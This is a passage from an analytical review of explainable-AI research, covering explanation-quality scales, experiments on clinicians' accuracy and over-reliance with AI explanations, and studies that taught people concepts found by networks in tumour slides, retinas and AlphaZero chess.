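The students also couldn't check whether the rationales were true, because they had no access to the patients' records. The design required them to assume that the predictions were correct and the quotations genuine. Li and colleagues defend this as a way to isolate the quality of the explanations from their accuracy. In a separate automatic test, they ran 22 checks on each rationale, for example whether each quotation appears in the record and whether the reasoning follows from it. Depending on the task and the language model, between 32% and 73%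 of the system's rationales failed at least one check. This is a strict standard, and most competing methods did worse, but the errors can be clinically relevant. One rationale cited a heart patient's declining ability to exercise, although the quoted passage mentioned only changes in weight.

A doctor who trusted that rationale would believe something false about the patient and might still rate the rationale highly on all ten SCS items. The program that flags unreliable steps caught this error, but Li and colleagues say the program is imperfect.

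### Trust and rival scales

Some researchers use questionnaires to study the effects of causability. *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance* (Shin, 2021) surveys users' attitudes to algorithms. It concludes that causability determines how much the different properties of explainability matter, and that explanatory cues increase trust and help users assess the quality of explanations.

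It is plausible that people trust a system more when they feel they understand it, but a survey is weak evidence that one causes the other. Someone who already likes a news app, for example, may rate both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly. More trust is also good only if the system is trustworthy. In Furby and colleagues' blackjack study, following the accurate model was nearly always wise, but a player who trusted the less accurate one equally would have followed bad advice in almost a fifth of cases.

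Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, criticise both the SCS and the usability scale for being designed for brevity rather than absolute validity. In their alternative, users rate how well they understand each input that an explanation might mention. If a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low, most people know what income is but can only guess how the bank measured character. Users rate the inputs before anyone builds the model, so its designers can favour those that people understand.

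Rossberg and colleagues developed their items with experts, focus groups and a pilot study, then analysed the answers of 1,440 participants. They produced two questionnaires, one with eight items for numerical inputs and one with nine for categories, and the items group together as intended. This is far more testing than the SCS has had. However, they state that the scale measures perceived understanding. An applicant who is sure that "character" means honesty, when the bank means the number of missed payments, could give the input a high rating despite misunderstanding it.

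Other scales measure related impressions. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) proposes an Explanation Satisfaction Scale for people who have worked with a system, and a separate checklist for independent researchers to judge the explanation. Eight volunteers tested the satisfaction scale on deliberately good and bad explanations, for example of how a car's cruise control works. Using known bad explanations is a better test than the SCS paper's single example, though eight people is very few. Schrills et al. (2024) focus on the user's experience instead, asking whether people feel that a system lets them be aware of how it processes information. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach introduced the TechTra Scales in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* to measure how transparent a technology seems and how much transparency its users want.

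### Feeling informed and being right

People can rate explanations favourably even if they hardly used them. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) had seven health professionals decide whether simulated patients should go to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home during a pandemic. A program advised them and explained its advice. The professionals mostly lacked the time to take in the explanations, and said they couldn't judge them properly. Yet they rated the explanations' usefulness 3.38 out of 5 on average.

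The program's advice came from the answers of ten people without medical expertise, but several of the professionals assumed it reflected what doctors generally do, and so changed their decisions when the program disagreed. One said that this assumption allowed him to ignore the explanations. No item on the SCS would have revealed the misunderstanding, because the professionals were unaware of it.

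Van der Waa and colleagues used a slightly adapted SCS in a way that suits it better, treating the answers as starting points for interviews rather than as a measurement. In the interviews, the professionals said the text took too long to read and suggested pictures instead. Users are the best source of this kind of information, and a designer can act on it immediately.

To find out whether users have understood a model correctly, researchers need questions with known answers. They could show a pathologist an explanation for one liver biopsy, ask what the network would conclude if the cells were not ballooned, and compare her prediction with the network's output. If people who agreed that "the explanations helped me to understand causality" also made better predictions, that would be some evidence that the item measures understanding of the model. Furby and colleagues collected both ratings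 and moves from the same blackjack players but reported them as group averages, so their results don't show whether players who felt they understood the model better also used it better.

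## Experiments with people who receive explanations

Researchers can also test an explanation by giving it to some people, withholding it from others and comparing their decisions. Such experiments don't rely on people to judge their own understanding. The result still depends on what the researchers count as success, because an explanation that makes doctors more accurate on average can also make them accept more of a model's mistakes.

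### Accuracy, over-reliance, prediction and confidence

Four outcomes matter most: how often the person and the model together reach the right answer, how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance), whether they can predict the model's answer, and how confident they are in their decisions.

Better accuracy can hide worse over-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the advice was correct in 75% of cases. One group saw only an overall recommendation. Another also saw a separate recommendation for each type of data, plus an explanation in words. This second group followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). If a share $p$ of the advice is correct, and people follow correct advice at rate $f$ and override wrong advice at rate $o$, they respond properly in a share

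$$A = pf + (1-p)\,o$$

of cases. With $p = 0.75$, this is 61.8% for the simple display and 66.9% for the richer one. But suppose people kept the same habits with a model that was right only 40% of the time. The simple display would then give 53.4% and the richer one 52.2%. The richer display made people readier to follow any advice, and hardly improved their ability to tell good advice from bad.

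An experiment can miss this if its advice is always right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, as it acknowledges, so it measured the improvement only in cases where following the advice was right.

In some experiments, people give an answer before they see the model's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two rates that researchers can calculate from these experiments. The first is the share of people who switch to the model's answer when they were wrong and the model is right. The second is the share who keep their answer when they were right and the model is wrong. Researchers can't measure reliance in cases where the person and the model agree from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect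 advice and act accordingly. People with this ability would score close to 100% on both rates, while someone who always follows the model scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment also needs a group that sees the model's answer without one. Suppose pathologists diagnose 70% of biopsies correctly on their own, 80% with a network's diagnosis, and 80% with the diagnosis and a heatmap. If the researchers left out the group that saw only the diagnosis, they would credit the heatmap with an improvement of 10 percentage points that came entirely from the network's diagnosis.

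### Fraudulent emails and two kinds of sparrow

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) included this group in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They recruited people in the UK online and analysed 6,959 decisions by 705 of them. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified photographs of sparrows as one of two species. Each person classified ten items and received no feedback.

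The model was a concept bottleneck with six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds. Some participants worked alone, and some saw only the model's answer. A third group also saw six boxes, one per concept, which were blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if not. The last group could click on a box to change the concept and see whether the model's answer changed. The model was right on eight of the ten items for every participant who saw its answers.

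| Share of correct answers | No support | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Clickable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Sparrows that the model got right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

With emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, but the three did not differ significantly from one another. The concepts helped on the emails that the model misclassified. People who saw the concepts got 68% of these emails right, while people who saw only the model's answer got 55% right ($p = 0.047$ after correction for multiple comparisons). Since the model misclassified only two of the ten emails, this difference adds less than 3 points to overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, both groups got about 87% of the other emails right. The concepts therefore seem to have helped people reject wrong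 answers without making them reject correct ones, which is what a good explanation should do.

The result is only just significant, and Bogani and colleagues report no such advantage for people who could click the concepts. The concepts may also only have undone the harm from a wrong answer. For legitimate emails that the model called fraudulent, seeing only its answer roughly halved the odds of a correct decision compared with no support (odds ratio 0.53). With concepts, the odds were about the same as without support (0.91, or 0.99 if the concepts were clickable).

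The sparrows were harder, and the model's answer alone did not significantly improve on no support ($p = 0.51$). Both versions with concepts did, but neither was significantly better than the answer alone. The improvement came from the birds that the model classified correctly. On the birds it got wrong, people with clickable concepts were right 60% of the time. The other groups' averages imply roughly 69% without support, 55% with only the answer and 50% with concepts that could not be changed. Rounding could shift these three figures by several points, and none of the differences was significant, but there is no sign that merely displaying concepts protected people from the model's mistakes.

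Clicking may have helped more. About a third of the people who could change the concepts (30 of 86) never did. Without them, the group's accuracy on sparrows rises to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer ($p = 0.049$), and its accuracy on the birds that the model got wrong rises to 65%. But people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the people who never clicked in the email study brought no comparable improvement. This only partly answers the objection, because care may matter more when people compare the markings on unfamiliar birds than when they judge the kind of email they receive every day.

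People's clicks are better evidence that they used the concepts sensibly. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had wrong and only 5% of those it had right. With emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. People were also more accurate on sparrows when they changed a concept than when they didn't (88% against 79%), but not on emails (82% against 83%). One reason may be that a striped chest is easier to recognise than an "operational tone". When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the labels for birds and 74% of those for emails.

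Bogani and colleagues conclude that such models are most likely to help if the task is hard, the concepts are easy to recognise and people actively use them. These conditions are plausible, but they come from comparing two studies that also differed in other ways, such as whether they used text or images. An experiment could test each condition separately, for instance by giving people birds that are equally hard to identify, with either vague or clear concepts.

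The baseline for the sparrows is also uncertain. The researchers excluded 196 people for failing attention checks. Of these, 130 had worked without support, and only 85 people remained in that group. If the exclusions left mainly careful people, 73% is too high an estimate of how well most people do alone, and the study underestimates the benefit of support. Bogani and colleagues suggest that people who worked without support may simply have missed the instructions hidden in the checks, because their screens otherwise contained little text.

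### Explanations in dermatologists' terms

Experts might benefit more from concepts because they already reason with them. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, had 14 dermatologists mark the features that distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 3,611 images. A network learned to recognise these features, such as grey patterns or white lines, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two signs of melanoma. Its explanation named the features and outlined them on the image, so doctors did not have to guess why a region mattered, as they would with a heatmap.

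The researchers tested the system on 116 clinicians, who diagnosed images alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and then with the explanation as well. Their average accuracy, with melanomas and moles counting equally, was 66.2% alone and 72.3% with the diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, not a statistically significant improvement ($p = 0.34$). It also raised agreement with the system's wrong diagnoses from 63.0% to 67.9%. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the explanations may have had no effect on over-reliance or increased it considerably.

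Chanda and colleagues report significant average increases of 12% in confidence and 18% in trust, but confidence rose only from about 7.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and trust from about 6.7 to 7.0. The percentages are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, which exaggerate increases. If one score doubles from 4 to 8 and another halves from 8 to 4, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, although the mean score stays the same. Even a small rise in confidence is a concern if accuracy does not rise with it, because a more confident doctor may be less likely to ask a colleague.

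The study also shows how little experts agree on which concepts apply. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the features that two clinicians chose for the same image overlapped by 0.28 on average, and the overlap between clinicians and the system was 0.27. Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment, which is fair in the sense that the system agrees with clinicians about as much as they agree with each other. But a clinician who reads the system's explanation will often find features that she would not have chosen.

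For moles, the system's most common explanation was "melanoma simulator". One annotator had chosen this label for most of the moles, and many participants disagreed with it. The network had learned one dermatologist's use of a term that the whole profession was supposed to share. When clinicians and the system agreed on melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if the clinicians' chosen features were similar to the system's (a correlation of 0.23). For moles, the correlation was slightly negative.

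*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) later found a small improvement in accuracy, using a more accurate version of the system and displaying only its most confident explanation. The 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with the system's diagnosis alone and 82.7% accurate with the explanation added ($p = 0.013$). Each dermatologist saw 16 images, so the average gain was less than half a correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

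All the dermatologists first saw the images with only the diagnosis, then saw the same images with explanations at least two weeks later. The researchers cite evidence that doctors rarely recognise medical images they have seen before. But the dermatologists could have improved through practice, or become used to the system, without remembering the images. Showing half of them the explanations first would have separated these effects from the effect of the explanations.

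The researchers also recorded where the dermatologists looked. When the dermatologists agreed with the system, their eyes paused on 14.2 points per image without explanations and 16.7 with them. When they disagreed, the numbers were 19.6 and 22.7. They evidently examined disputed cases more closely, but eye movements don't measure whether they understood what they were looking at.

### Heatmaps and a biased model

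If explanations protect doctors from bad advice, the benefit should be clearest when a model relies on something plainly irrelevant. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* experiment, which the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* summarises. The researchers asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to read case descriptions and X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the model's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

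Without a model, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The researchers also used deliberately biased models, one of which rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. With heatmaps, the loss was still 9.1 points, as *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports. The university's summary gives no margins of error, so it is unclear whether the heatmaps made any real difference, but they didn't prevent most of the loss in accuracy.

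These heatmaps were informative about the model. For the model biased by age, they marked bones instead of the lungs, and bone density falls with age. To benefit, a clinician had to notice this, realise that bone density is not evidence of pneumonia, and decide to ignore the prediction. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A sentence such as "this prediction depends mainly on the patient's age" would have left them much less to work out, although the experiment did not test one.

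In one study, adding heatmaps to a model's predictions did little to improve specialists' accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time with the scans alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review describes this as one of the more reliable studies in the field, and rates only eight (15.7%) of the studies it covers as having a low risk of bias.

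Showing people similar cases may help them more than marking which inputs mattered in a single case. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises experiments by Chen and colleagues in which people without special expertise classified rows of a table or short texts. Only explanations that showed similar examples improved their performance. For the tables, people who saw which inputs had influenced the model did worse than those who received no advice.

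### Explanations written by language models

A language model can generate explanations in ordinary medical English. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. One group had no support, and the other three received text from GPT-4, now an old model. Depending on the group, the text contained a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

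Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy the most. Radiologists who received it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without support (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only a diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists being better able to judge whether the model was right.

Their data support this only in comparison with the list. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists with the list still gave its top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the reason given for it was correct. Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses in 30% of cases, no visible improvement on the 25% to 31% among those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

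Better advice may explain part of the gain, because GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 patients when asked for step-by-step reasoning and on 15 when it gave a simple diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning after adjusting for whether the advice was correct ($p = 0.016$). When they kept only the patients for whom all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the advantage was no longer significant, and the group with the list had the highest accuracy (95.8%, against 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with a simple diagnosis). This comparison leaves out many patients, so it can't rule out a benefit, but it makes the format look less important than the main result suggests.

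The model alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so on these cases the radiologists would have done better to copy its answers than to evaluate its explanations.

Language models can also cite sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin diseases and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No physician saw CORA's answers without the sources, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the sources.

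It does show when physicians changed their minds. In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and in 48 the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong.

| Physician's view of the sources | Switched to CORA's correct answer | Kept own correct answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

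Physicians had good reason to rely on answers that the sources supported. When most of the physicians who checked an answer found support for it in the sources, it was correct 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But in the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a mistake, relying on that support led physicians to abandon 15 correct answers.

The table doesn't prove that the citations caused these decisions. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, even though the instructions were to answer the two questions separately. Randomly showing some physicians the answer without its sources would be a better test.

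### Comparing explanations and experts

The comparisons with a group that saw only the model's answer allow a rough estimate of what explanations add to accuracy.

| Explanation | Participants | Gain over the answer alone, in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, emails | Lay people | 2 ($p = 1$) | Bogani and colleagues |
| Clickable concepts, sparrows | Lay people | 4 ($p = 0.64$) | Bogani and colleagues |
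| Skin features | Clinicians | 0.9 ($p = 0.34$) | Chanda and colleagues, 2024 |
| Skin features, one at a time | Dermatologists | 2.8 ($p = 0.013$) | Chanda and colleagues, 2025 |
| Heatmaps, ordinary model | Hospital clinicians | 1.5 (no $p$ given) | University of Michigan |
| Heatmaps | Neurosurgeons | 0.8 (not significant) | *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* |
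| Step-by-step reasoning | Radiologists | 7.2 ($p = 0.040$) | Spitzer and colleagues |

All the differences are positive, so explanations probably help a little on average. The two significant differences could also be due to practice for the dermatologists and better advice for the radiologists. Heatmaps have the smallest gains of the three types, which would make sense because a reader can check a named feature or a step of reasoning against the image. But the studies differ in their tasks, models and participants, and none of them compared heatmaps, concepts and written reasoning on the same patients.

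There is no consistent evidence that experts benefit more from explanations than novices. In the 2024 skin study, clinicians with more experience examining skin under magnification gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely did such examinations were the most accurate group when shown the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when the explanation was added. The 2025 study found no relationship with experience, though it measured experience by years in the profession instead of how often the dermatologists used the technique. Spitzer and colleagues found similar patterns among more and less experienced radiologists. Knowing the particular terms in an explanation may matter more than years of practice.

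### Whether anyone measured causal understanding

None of these experiments with clinicians reports a test of causal understanding, although causability is supposed to measure it. An explanation can improve a doctor's decisions by drawing her attention to a spot she had overlooked, even if she doesn't learn why the model gave its answer or what caused the disease.

Asking people to predict a model's output comes closer to testing whether they understand it. Bogani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which concept explanations helped people do this. They could have asked their own participants to predict, before clicking on a concept, whether the model's answer would change. The model's response would have shown at once whether they were right.

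Even a participant who understood the six boxes perfectly would sometimes have failed such a test. The instructions warned participants that the same combination of boxes could lead to different answers, because the model's answer also depended on how strongly it had detected each concept, which the boxes did not show. Clicking on a box set the concept to full strength, so clicking could not reveal the detected strength either.

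To measure understanding of the disease, researchers would need to ask questions about patients, such as whether treating a finding would change the outcome, and check the answers against clinical evidence instead of the model. They would also have to ask these questions before and after the explanation, since a specialist may already know most of the answers.

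## Teaching people what a machine found

The explanations in these experiments mostly used concepts that people could already recognise, such as white lines on a mole. But a network may respond to something useful that nobody has a word for. To teach it to people, researchers have to isolate it, show examples and check whether people can recognise it in new cases. They have tried this with colon tumours, retinas and chess positions.

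### Tumour cells among fat cells

Chemotherapy after surgery helps only a small subset of patients with stage II colorectal cancer, and doctors find it hard to identify them. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) developed a network that predicts from tissue slides which patients will die of their cancer. They used 3,652 cases from Graz and gave the network data on the patients' survival, but no labels for the features a pathologist would look for. On two further groups of patients, its AUROC for five-year survival was 0.70 and 0.69, which is useful but far from perfect.

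Nine standard facts about each case, such as the patient's age and how deep the tumour had grown, accounted for only 18% of the variation in the survival network's scores. To find out what else the scores depended on, the researchers used a different network, which had learned to judge whether ordinary photographs look alike. They used its embeddings of 100,000 small patches of tumour to sort the patches into 200 clusters of similar ones. They then measured what share of each patient's tumour fell into each cluster, and fitted a linear formula that predicted the survival network's score from these shares. The 200 shares together accounted for 73% of the variation in one group of patients and 80% in the other. Ten of them accounted for about 60%.

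The patches in one cluster had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest cluster and 1.03 for patches where the tumour had invaded blood or lymph vessels, which pathologists already knew was a bad sign. Pathologists who reviewed the patches described small groups of abnormal tumour cells among a lot of fat, and the researchers called this the tumour-adipose feature. The amount of this feature alone predicted five-year survival almost as well as the whole network did, with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.68.

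The clusters came from another network's embedding, so they show what the survival scores correlate with, not how the survival network computes them. The clusters also may not correspond to anything biological. One of the ten most informative clusters consisted of out-of-focus patches, mostly of low-grade tumour.

Wulczyn and colleagues tested whether five people could learn the feature. The participants studied 50 patches from the cluster, then practised on 50 more patches with feedback. The test had 200 new patches, half from the cluster. The two pathologists agreed with the clustering algorithm on 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches, and the three participants who were not anatomic pathologists agreed on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%.

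These are high scores, but all five people were co-authors of the study. The scores are also weak evidence of medical understanding, since people without a pathologist's training did at least as well as the pathologists. Real slides are harder than the test because the feature is much rarer there. If one patch in a hundred contains it, and a reader correctly judges 90% of the patches with the feature and 90% of those without it, about eleven of every twelve patches she flags will be false alarms. Wulczyn and colleagues say that pathologists would need guidelines to score whole cases consistently, and that researchers still had to show that such scores predict survival.

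Later work suggests that the sign is real. Pathologists have themselves observed a similar one, in which tumour cells at the invading edge directly touch fat cells. The meta-analysis *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* reports that the two signs overlap substantially, and that patients in whom the machine-derived feature is widespread are at higher risk than those with only a little of it. All the studies it includes are retrospective. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) also links the two signs, though several of its authors also worked on the original study. The overlap makes the feature more trustworthy, but it also makes the machine's contribution less unusual, because people could see much the same thing through a microscope.

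Nobody knows why the feature predicts death. It predicted survival even among tumours of the same depth category, which suggests that it does more than mark tumours that have grown deep enough to reach the fat outside the bowel wall. Wulczyn and colleagues mention other possibilities. Fat cells may help the tumour grow, as researchers have suggested for other cancers. The fat may be a sign of obesity or inflammatory bowel disease. Or the feature may mark tumours that spread in irregular strands instead of pushing forward as a smooth front. Which explanation is right matters for treatment. If fat cells feed the tumour, a drug that interrupts the supply might help, but it would do nothing if the fat only happens to lie beside an irregular edge.

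The pathologists therefore gained a reliable sign but no causal understanding, which puts them at Pearl's level of seeing. The same is true of a related result in *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, where machine-learned tissue features were associated with spread to the lymph nodes even after the researchers accounted for known clinical variables.

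### Male and female retinas

Ophthalmologists don't learn to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but in 2018 Poplin and colleagues described a network that could, with an AUROC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated this result. Several other networks have since learned the task.

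In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find out what such networks respond to and to teach it to doctors. They assumed heatmaps and similar pictures are too ambiguous to count as findings, so they used them only to generate guesses. They trained their own network on photographs of healthy eyes. It was much weaker than Poplin's, with an AUROC of 0.66 on images from a public collection and 0.73 on images from Vancouver.

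The heatmaps mainly marked the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers also had a program gradually alter photographs to make the network's answer more strongly "male" or "female". The "male" versions developed thick tubes that looked like vessels, and their optic discs became sharper and more prominent. Delavari and colleagues used these pictures to come up with 14 guesses that they could test by measurement, for example that men have larger optic discs or more branches in their retinal vessels.

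They checked all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine differences were significant. Five of these nine were significant again in another 400 photographs, after correction for multiple comparisons. In male eyes, the vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker. Some of these five signs may overlap, because vessels with more branches usually also have more branching points and a greater total length.

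None of the guesses about the optic disc itself (its size, brightness and sharpness) passed both checks, although the altered pictures had made the disc look prominent. A doctor taught directly from those pictures might have learned unreliable signs.

In the teaching experiment, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people without relevant experience tried to pick the male photograph from each of 100 male-female pairs. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, so both groups were close to guessing. Training took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. The ophthalmologists got 74.3% of the practice pairs right. They did significantly better on the test after training than on the one before ($p < 0.001$), with a very large effect ($d = 2.63$).

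The network's AUROC of 0.73 means that it would pick the male photograph in about 73% of male-female pairs from Vancouver, so we can compare it with the doctors' practice result. After 15 minutes, the doctors did about as well as the network that had inspired their lesson, though the two may have been tested on different images. The doctors still did far worse than Poplin's network.

The experiment doesn't show that the named features helped. Everyone received both the presentation and the practice, and people might have learned just as much from practising on 50 pairs with feedback alone. A group that only practised would have settled this. The study also didn't test whether the network relies on the five differences. They are facts about eyes that researchers found with the network's help, which fits Boge and Mosig's proposal to treat explanations as hypotheses about the sample.

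A network may not be necessary for such discoveries. Delavari and colleagues cite a study by Yamashita and colleagues, who compared about 40 measurements chosen from clinical knowledge and combined the useful ones to identify sex with 77.9% accuracy. But Yamashita's team did not correct for testing so many measurements, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance.

The ophthalmologists already knew the direction of causation, since blood vessels don't determine anyone's sex, but they did not learn why men's retinas have more vessels. The reason could be anything from hormones to body size. The five differences are probably only part of what the best networks use. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the features behind predictions of sex as elusive, even with heatmaps and measurements.

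The researchers acknowledge that identifying a patient's sex from a photograph has little clinical value. They chose the task because the labels are easy to get and nobody could do it. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) examined whether diabetic damage to the retina looks different in men and women in a more practical follow-up, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. They used 2,967 photographs and matched the two groups for age, ethnicity and severity of disease, among other things. Doctors currently don't consider sex when they diagnose or treat this condition, except in pregnancy.

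### Chess plans from AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that many human chess concepts can still be predicted from its embeddings. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not have.

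They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In any position, the program explores many possible sequences of moves and chooses one. Let $z_t^+$ be the embedding after $t$ moves of the chosen sequence, and $z_t^-$ the embedding after $t$ moves of a worse one. The researchers searched for a direction $v$ with

$$v^\top z_t^+ \geq v^\top z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \leq T,$$

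while keeping the sum of the absolute values in $v$ as small as possible, so that the direction involves few of the embedding's numbers. (The method needs some margin in the inequality, since otherwise $v = 0$ would always be the best answer.) A concept in this sense is something that AlphaZero's plan increases more than the rejected plan does. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

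This procedure yields many directions, and most are useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues tested each one on an earlier version of AlphaZero. They collected further positions that satisfied the same inequalities and picked a version that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this weaker version to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the directions.

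A filter for novelty came next. The researchers computed AlphaZero's embeddings for positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own, and extracted the main directions of each set, $u_i^h$ for the human games and $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's. A concept's novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\rVert^2.$$

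The score is positive if $k$ directions from AlphaZero's games reproduce the concept better than $k$ directions from human games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of 1,000 candidates, only 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

The novelty score compares AlphaZero with what grandmasters play, which isn't quite the same as what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky in a timed game against a human.

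Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

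| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47% correct. (The last entry may be a misprint for 7 of 16, which would fit the reported gain of 6%.) Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but this seems too small. With eight gains, two losses and a total of 11 extra puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The improvement would then still be significant, but less strongly, with $p$ around 0.02 at best.

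The grandmasters may have improved for a simpler reason than learning new concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, they may just have learned that the answer is usually a move that looks wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely search for surprising moves. They trained the weaker AlphaZero on random positions as a control, but the human experiment had no such control. They could have shown some grandmasters solutions for unrelated concepts and tested whether those players also improved. Some of the benefit may well be general, because the weaker AlphaZero also got better at random positions after studying a concept. The researchers call the human result only a proof of concept.

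The chess players probably came closer to causal understanding than the pathologists or ophthalmologists did, because they could test what they had learned by changing the position. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats it to e3. White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which looks like a bad trade, but the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king and White is better. Without that advance, White would be lost. A player can check this by setting up the board with the pawn unmoved and playing on, but a doctor can't remove the fat from a tumour to see whether the patient survives.

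But understanding this plan doesn't make clear what it has in common with the others in its group. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, and Schut and colleagues admit that the exact link between the two is unclear. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. The grandmaster may have grasped whatever unites the puzzles, or may just have become more willing to sacrifice.

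### New words for machine concepts

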